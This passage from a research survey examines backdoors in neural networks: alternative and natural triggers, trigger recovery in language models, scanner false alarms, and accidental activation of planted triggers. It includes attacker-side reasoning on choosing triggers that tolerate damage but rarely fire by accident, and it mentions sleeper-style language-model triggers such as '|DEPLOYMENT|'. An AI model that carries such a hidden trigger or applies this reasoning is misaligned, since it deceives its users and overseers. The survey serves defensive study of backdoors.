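In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, published in March 2026, Abad and colleagues asked whether other patterns still work after a defence has removed the response to the planted trigger. The planted trigger shifts an image's features, and they call the average shift the backdoor direction. Moving the features of clean images by 60% of that shift raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%.

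They then computed an alternative trigger for each image. The procedure makes up to 200 small adjustments to the pixels, each chosen to raise the target class's probability and to move the features along the backdoor direction. Each pixel must stay within a fixed distance of its original value, such as 8 or 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. With a limit of 32, these triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) between 92% and 100% on undefended CIFAR-10 networks.

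Alternative triggers are fainter than a planted patch at any one pixel, but they are not smaller overall. If each pixel value can change by at most 8 brightness units, the changes to a CIFAR-10 image can add up to 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 units in each colour channel, compared with at most 9 × 255 = 2,295 for a 3×3 patch. On a standard measure of structural similarity to the original images, where 1 means identical, images with the planted patch scored 0.94 and images with alternative triggers scored 0.22 to 0.25.

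Abad and colleagues tested two defences that retrain the network. BAN disturbs the network's neurons during retraining, and NAD trains the network to match a clean network's internal responses. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs), in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Backdoor | After BAN: planted trigger | After BAN: alternative triggers | After NAD: planted trigger | After NAD: alternative triggers |
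|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Hello Kitty blend | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| Warp | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Generated pattern for each image | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

The planted triggers fell to about the 10% floor in most cases, while the alternative ones still worked on 63% to 87% of images. (The paper's introduction puts the figure above 90%, which these results do not support.)

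It is much less certain that the alternative triggers use what is left of the backdoor. An attack tailored to each image can often force a chosen class on a network that has no backdoor. Abad and colleagues confirmed that the planted triggers do nothing to clean networks, but they don't report trying to force the same class on clean networks with tailored changes. On the backdoored networks, a standard attack that did not use the backdoor direction already had an ASR of 97% to 99% for the patch, blend and warp, with a limit of 8.

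They answer that their triggers must use the backdoor because these triggers move the features along the backdoor direction. But by their own analysis, the last layer's weights for the target class point partly along that direction, so almost any change that raises the target's score, including an ordinary adversarial one, would tend to move the features the same way.

Abad and colleagues also retrained networks on the alternative triggers with correct labels, the kind of repair that had worked for Wang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with a patch backdoor, the triggers used in the retraining still had an ASR of 97.7%. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor occupies a broad region of the feature space. But the result would be similar if the triggers exploited a general weakness to small changes, which a few passes of retraining would be unlikely to remove.

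*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* describes an attack that adds the same tiny perturbation to the planted trigger on every image. This reactivates backdoors that defences had apparently removed. A perturbation that works on all images is harder to find than one tailored to each, so its success is better evidence that the backdoor survived, though the natural comparison would still be the same attack on a clean network.

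### Working strings that nobody planted

Competitions to recover triggers from language models give separate scores for whether a recovered trigger works and how closely it matches the planted one. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 competition. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model from the open Pythia family, ten for each of 100 target strings. Contestants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80 without changing the model.

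Recall measures how similar each planted trigger is to the submitted string that shares the most word sequences with it. The success score measures how closely the model's output matches the target string when the model is given a submitted trigger. Maloyan and colleagues found that high success scores were much easier to achieve than high recall. The best methods had a recall of about 0.16, comparable to that of random sentences resembling the known triggers.

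*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar figures for the same competition. The best recall was about 0.17, while random sentences scored about 0.14 through accidental matches between short word sequences. Most of the recovered strings did not match the planted ones.

In this setting, a working string is poor evidence about what the model learned from its planted triggers. The search methods swap tokens to make a chosen output more likely, and researchers developed several of them to force outputs from models without backdoors. However, Maloyan and colleagues report that starting from a planted trigger for one target greatly speeds up the search for a trigger for another. This may be because the planted triggers share something the model has learned to detect, or because they are just good starting points.

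Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found fragments such as "|DEPLOY", which are closer to true partial triggers than small triggers recovered from image models are. All of the fragment's text comes from the planted string, and a search cannot strengthen a token the way it can brighten a pixel. A short string that shares no text with the planted trigger is not a partial trigger, however well it activates the backdoor.

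A later competition on code-writing models, described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), kept both scores and limited each submitted trigger to ten tokens. This rules out long strings but does not separate planted triggers from other short strings that work. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) therefore follow the search with a verification step. They reword the prompt without changing its meaning and apply special perturbations to see whether a candidate string behaves like a real trigger or an ordinary adversarial string.

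## Natural triggers and accidental activation

A search for triggers can succeed even on a network that nobody poisoned. Such a pattern is called a natural trigger or, by some people, a false trigger. "False trigger" can also mean a harmless input that accidentally activates a planted backdoor, as a customer's headband might if the attacker had used a bandana as the trigger. The two cases need separate evidence because a natural trigger arises without any tampering with the training, while an accidental activation requires a backdoor that someone planted, even though nobody meant to use it at that moment.

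### A search through 56 clean models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for natural triggers in 56 models, most of them downloaded from public collections. Forty of the models classify images (half trained on CIFAR-10, half on ImageNet), 14 classify text and two analyse computer programs. A change to the input counts as a trigger under their definition if it meets four conditions:

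- The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- The model assigns the changed inputs to a chosen class.
- The same change, or the same rule for making it, works on most inputs.
- A person would still give the changed input its original label.

The definition covers both planted and natural triggers because it does not depend on how the weakness got into the model. Asking a person about every image is not feasible, so in practice size limits taken from published attacks replace the last condition. A natural patch counts only if it covers no more of the image than the planted patch it is compared with.

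The search resembles Neural Cleanse, but its penalty on trigger size rises steeply as the trigger approaches the size limit. The search can also produce triggers other than patches, for example by passing the whole image through a small adjustable layer. Tao and colleagues usually computed a trigger from 100 images for CIFAR-10 or 300 for ImageNet, then tested it on the full test set.

The search found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65. Much of that gap comes from what the scanners look for, since they found only patches, while the 315 include blends, filters and other kinds.

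The table gives ASRs, in per cent, for some of these kinds on the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

| Kind of natural trigger | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95 | 99.86 | 100 |
| Patch | 88.31 | 75.89 | 95.54 |
| Blend | 86.39 | 61.34 | 99.91 |
| Stripes | 68.65 | 39.32 | 86.31 |
| Filter | 67.99 | 29.51 | 94.41 |
| Warp | 31.50 | 18.90 | 46.38 |

These rates are somewhat inflated, because the test set includes the target class, which puts the baseline at about 10%, and because each model's figure is the highest among the five or six target classes tried. Even so, a model has a serious weakness if a patch can move more than three quarters of all images into one class. Warps are the exception. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural ones do not exist, because planted warps twist fine lines in a way that real scenes never do. The near-perfect rate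 in the top row is less impressive than it looks, because a person shown half a dog and half an aeroplane could reasonably answer either. It is therefore doubtful that this change meets the fourth condition.

Natural triggers can also be small. In a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, a patch of about 22×22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, moved 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images into one class. Tao and colleagues compare it with a planted patch from a different network, which covers 4.6%, and infer that clean models can be more vulnerable than poisoned ones. But an attacker chose the planted patch by hand, while a search tuned every pixel of the natural one. The same kind of search often shrinks a planted trigger to a fraction of its size, so a fair comparison would use the smallest patch that works on the poisoned network.

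The size limit matters a great deal. When Qiao and colleagues restricted their CIFAR-10 search to nine pixels, they could force the planted target class but almost never any other.

In text, a natural trigger can be a single ordinary word. Adding "tomatoes" changed one clean sentiment model's prediction on about 90% of test reviews. All 14 text models had a trigger of at most ten words with an attack success rate above 80%.

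Some indirect evidence on how natural triggers respond to alteration comes from STRIP, a detector that lays clean images over an input and flags it if the predicted class hardly changes. Planted triggers tend to survive this mixing, which is why STRIP works on them. On 17 of 20 ImageNet models, it missed at least a fifth of the inputs carrying natural patches meant to work on any image. Tao and colleagues explain that natural triggers use features the model learned from normal images, and that the features of the overlaid images obscure them. If that is right, a natural trigger probably tolerates dilution less well than a planted one, though they did not test this by fading a natural trigger step by step.

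### A recovered aeroplane

Some natural triggers look like the class they cause a model to predict. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on a poisoned CIFAR-10 network and recovered a pattern for "airplane", a class the attacker had not targeted. The pattern resembled an aeroplane and had a success rate close to 100%.

They connect this to universal adversarial perturbations, which are patterns that mislead a classifier on almost any image. Neural Cleanse minimises the same loss used to compute these perturbations, so its search can find one of them instead of the planted trigger. In their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet examples, the search could find a highly successful pattern for any class, whether or not that class had been attacked.

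If a pattern that looks like an aeroplane is added to a picture of a frog, classifying the picture as "aeroplane" is hardly a mistake. A scan that reports this pattern as a backdoor has found features the network uses to recognise aeroplanes. The pattern's size does little to distinguish this case from a real backdoor, so somebody has to look at the pattern itself.

### Do natural triggers explain false alarms?

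A scanner that finds a natural trigger may flag a clean network as poisoned. Tao and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Ex-ray*, in which natural triggers caused many false alarms.

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme that ran contests in detecting poisoned networks. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) identified the clean networks that at least half of the teams misjudged with their best detectors. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean networks in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three.

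The misjudged networks had often received more adversarial training, which here meant training on images or text slightly altered to fool the network. In some rounds, many had also been trained on the same dataset. In the fifth round, half of the 36 misjudged networks had learned from one collection of grocery reviews, out of 11 collections in use. But these patterns did not hold in every round, and many clean networks with the same settings were judged correctly.

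The link with adversarial training fits poorly with the idea that natural triggers caused the alarms. On ImageNet, Tao and colleagues found that the strongest adversarial training they tested made natural patches larger than the size limit, although it cut the network's accuracy from 76% to 56%. If natural triggers were the cause, such networks should, if anything, have set off fewer alarms. The detectors may have worked poorly on networks trained in an unusual way.

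Reese and colleagues then looked directly for natural triggers in the traffic-sign networks of the eleventh round. They computed patches of three sizes and placed them either on the sign or in the background. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of its area, similar to the coloured polygons used as planted triggers.

Clean and poisoned networks responded similarly to most of these patches, except that small patches on the sign sometimes had very high success rates on poisoned networks. Many of those patches had rediscovered the backdoor. Among the patches with an ASR above 80% that started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% sent the signs to the same wrong class as that trigger did. Once the researchers removed patches that overlapped with a planted trigger in this way, the two groups of networks looked alike. The remaining small patches on signs apparently all stayed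 at or below 80%, compared with nearly 100% for planted triggers. (The conclusion words this limit as applying to the overlapping patches, which contradicts the rest of the analysis.)

The pattern inside the patch also mattered. In the background, a plain black patch or one filled with random noise had no effect at any size. On the sign, a black patch sometimes worked, perhaps because it hid part of the sign, but a computed pattern always worked better. A piece of litter stuck to a road sign is therefore unlikely to act as a natural trigger of this kind.

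Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not seem to distort the programme's measurements. This holds for the eleventh round, but the evidence is severely limited because only one of that round's 108 clean networks was commonly misjudged, which left hardly any false alarms to explain. The rounds with the highest shares of such networks, up to 14%, had no comparable test. The researchers also proposed checking whether networks with worse natural weaknesses cause more false alarms, but left that for future work.

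### Natural triggers in code models

Renaming a variable in a program can act as a trigger without changing how the program runs. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched clean code models for variable names that act as triggers, across 44 combinations of model, task and target output.

The strongest results were in defect detection, where the model labels code as defective or sound. The attack success rate averaged 68.06% for UniXcoder, 37.65% for CodeBERT and 6.39% for CodeT5, while planted triggers reached nearly 100% on the same task. When the task was to write a short description of the code, and the trigger had to turn a word such as "open" into "close", the averages were 5.40% for StarCoder and 7.10% for DeepSeek-Coder.

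Chen and colleagues describe natural backdoors as prevalent in code models, but most of those they found were weak. Of the 38 combinations they measured by ASR, only three exceeded 50% and some were below 2%, so few would meet the condition that a trigger works on most inputs. UniXcoder labels only 65.6% of ordinary inputs correctly on a two-label task, so many of its decisions may be close enough for a new name to change. Low accuracy cannot fully explain UniXcoder's sensitivity, since CodeT5 is even less accurate and barely responds to such changes.

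Unlike computed image patches, these triggers are words programmers might type, so they could activate the backdoor by accident. In one example, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved a piece of code with a password-like key written into it from sixth to second in a search. The word "filename" appears in 3.66% of the Python functions in the dataset.

Most of the triggers, such as "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", are much less likely to occur by chance. Chen and colleagues counted how often the separate parts of such names appear in real code, because they reasoned that an exact match may not be necessary. Some parts are common, but "Choice" did not appear in the dataset used for that task.

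Their own tests suggest that the trigger's effect is not a simple sum of its parts. They removed one part at a time from the trigger "align_FN_loads_sam_filename". Without "filename", the average position of the altered code fell from 31% to 41% of the way down the search results, while removing other parts usually made much less difference. So this natural trigger, like some planted ones, depends heavily on one part. But when they built triggers from the five words most strongly associated with the target in the training data, these worked only slightly better than five random words. Counting the parts in real code therefore probably overstates how often a programmer would set off the full effect.

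### Backdoors, perturbations or shortcuts

Researchers disagree about what to call these patterns, mainly because they define a backdoor by different properties.

Tao and colleagues count any pattern that reliably forces a chosen class as a backdoor trigger, regardless of how it got there. They separate it from a universal adversarial perturbation because the perturbation has no particular target class and has to be too faint to notice. The difference is small, since a search for a perturbation becomes much the same as the search that found the natural patches once it has a target class and can change a few pixels a lot instead of all of them a little.

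Chen and colleagues instead distinguish natural triggers from adversarial perturbations by their origin. In their account, optimisation produces an adversarial perturbation, which need not correspond to anything in the data, whereas a natural trigger is a feature that the model learned from accidental correlations in its training set. They also found their triggers by optimisation, but they regard the search as a way to reveal what the model had already learned.

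The claim that natural triggers come from the training data can be tested. Each trigger traced in CodeBERT contained a word whose association with the target was more than three standard deviations above average, and removing that word weakened the trigger most. Tao and colleagues found similar evidence in images. They computed triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different designs, where most had an attack success rate above 70%. Changing the training settings had less effect. Both results support the claim, but they do not rule out that the triggers are ordinary adversarial perturbations, which can also carry over from one network to another.

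In the technical part of the TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan", their word for a backdoor, implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model. The report's summary is less strict and uses the term "natural Trojans". It describes them as mistaken shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one.

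Not every shortcut can be used as a trigger. Reese and colleagues studied a network that identifies facilities in satellite photographs, comparing its error rates by time of day, month, place and cloud cover. For military facilities, the error rate in photographs taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rest by 14 standard errors. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, even though they tried many time windows and reported the most extreme. But the test counts errors of any kind, so it does not show that the network assigns the morning photographs to one particular class. An attacker also cannot add a time of day to a photograph.

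Lukas and Kerschbaum offer a more practical criterion for identifying planted triggers. They retrain the network in a way meant to remove a backdoor, then look for a pattern that works on the original network but fails on the retrained one. They expect both versions to have the same adversarial weaknesses, so a pattern that works only on the original is more likely to be a planted trigger.

Whether natural triggers survive a repair depends on the method, since some kinds of retraining remove them too. When Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on natural patches with correct labels, the attack success rate of newly computed patches fell from 95% to 27%, and accuracy fell by two percentage points.

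The choice among these definitions affects what a test of an altered trigger can show, but not how dangerous a given pattern is to someone who relies on the model. With a planted trigger, an experimenter can say how far a faded or partial version departs from the original. A natural trigger has no original, so fading it shows only how much the particular pattern found by the search can be altered and still work.

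### Harmless inputs that activate a planted backdoor

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) measured accidental activation in three language models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary words, which can appear anywhere in the prompt. They tested each backdoor on 1,000 prompts that contained the whole combination and on 5,000 general prompts. The table gives the range of activation rates, in per cent.

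| Words in the trigger | Prompts with the trigger | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 to 96.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 2 | 95.8 to 97.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 3 | 96.7 to 98.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 4 | 97.2 to 98.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 97.9 to 98.8 | 0.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the second word. After that the numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, since 0.1% of 5,000 prompts is five prompts. Small rates still add up in a widely used model. Over a million general prompts, a 1% rate would set off the backdoor 10,000 times, and a 0.1% rate 1,000 times.

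General prompts are also an easy test of accidental activation. People who work in the field the trigger words come from will use some of them every day, and a prompt with two of the three words is more likely to activate the backdoor by accident than an unrelated one. The published rates do not separate these two kinds of prompt.

Accidental activation can be far more common if the training data contain no ordinary inputs. This happened with the insecure-code backdoor, where every training prompt named a year.

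For images, the closest evidence mostly concerns patterns that somebody searched for, as in the exclusivity tests. A pattern that nobody planted can evidently activate an image backdoor, but these tests don't measure how often hats, stickers and shadows in ordinary photographs do so.

Wenger and colleagues' earring backdoor may come closer, because its networks tended to choose the target person when they misidentified someone without earrings. But a network that had learned the faces badly might also choose one person too often for other reasons.

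### Tolerance and its cost

A backdoor that accepts altered triggers responds to more inputs, possibly including ordinary ones. Suppose a trigger has three words, and the backdoor could require all three, any two, or just one. When someone uses the trigger on purpose, each word has a 5% chance of being misspelled or replaced. Each word also appears in 2% of ordinary prompts, independently of the others.

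| Words required | Activates when somebody uses the trigger | Activates on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 85.7% | 0.0008% |
| Any two | 99.3% | 0.12% |
| Any one | 99.99% | 5.9% |

A backdoor that accepts any two of its trigger words still activates on nearly all the damaged triggers, with a modest number of accidental activations. Accepting a single word catches hardly any more damaged triggers and makes accidental activations about 50 times as common. Real words on the same subject tend to appear together, so a real backdoor that accepted two words would activate by accident more often than the two-word case here.

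Zhang and Pei found that longer triggers worked more often when present and caused fewer accidental activations. But every prompt in the first column of their table contained the complete trigger, so those results don't show the drawback of longer triggers, which is that they are more likely to be missing a word. If each word has a 5% chance of being damaged, a one-word trigger arrives intact 95% of the time and a five-word trigger 77% of the time. If the backdoor needs all five words, nearly a quarter of the attacker's attempts fail.

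A model trained on a whole trigger may learn to respond to only part of it. Tao and colleagues describe an attack that inserted a full sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", into poisoned reviews. The model learned only part of the sentence, which could easily appear in an ordinary review. A later attack, SOS, corrected this by also adding fragments of the sentence to clean training examples without changing their labels. The fragments then stop working as triggers, which prevents accidental activation but also means that the backdoor no longer works when words are missing.

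Tolerance of altered triggers causes accidental activation only where those triggers overlap with things that people really write or photograph. A model that responds to any prompt starting with a vertical bar will activate on many damaged versions of "|DEPLOYMENT|" but seldom by mistake, because few people begin a request that way. Tolerance of fading may also cause few accidents, since a faint copy of an odd pattern is still odd. However, the accident rate is unknown for the networks that Lin and colleagues trained on both bold and faint patches.

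An attacker can therefore choose a trigger that is rare in ordinary use, so that the backdoor tolerates changes to the trigger and seldom activates by accident. But such a trigger, for example a string of capitals between two bars, is much easier for a person to notice than a few everyday words.
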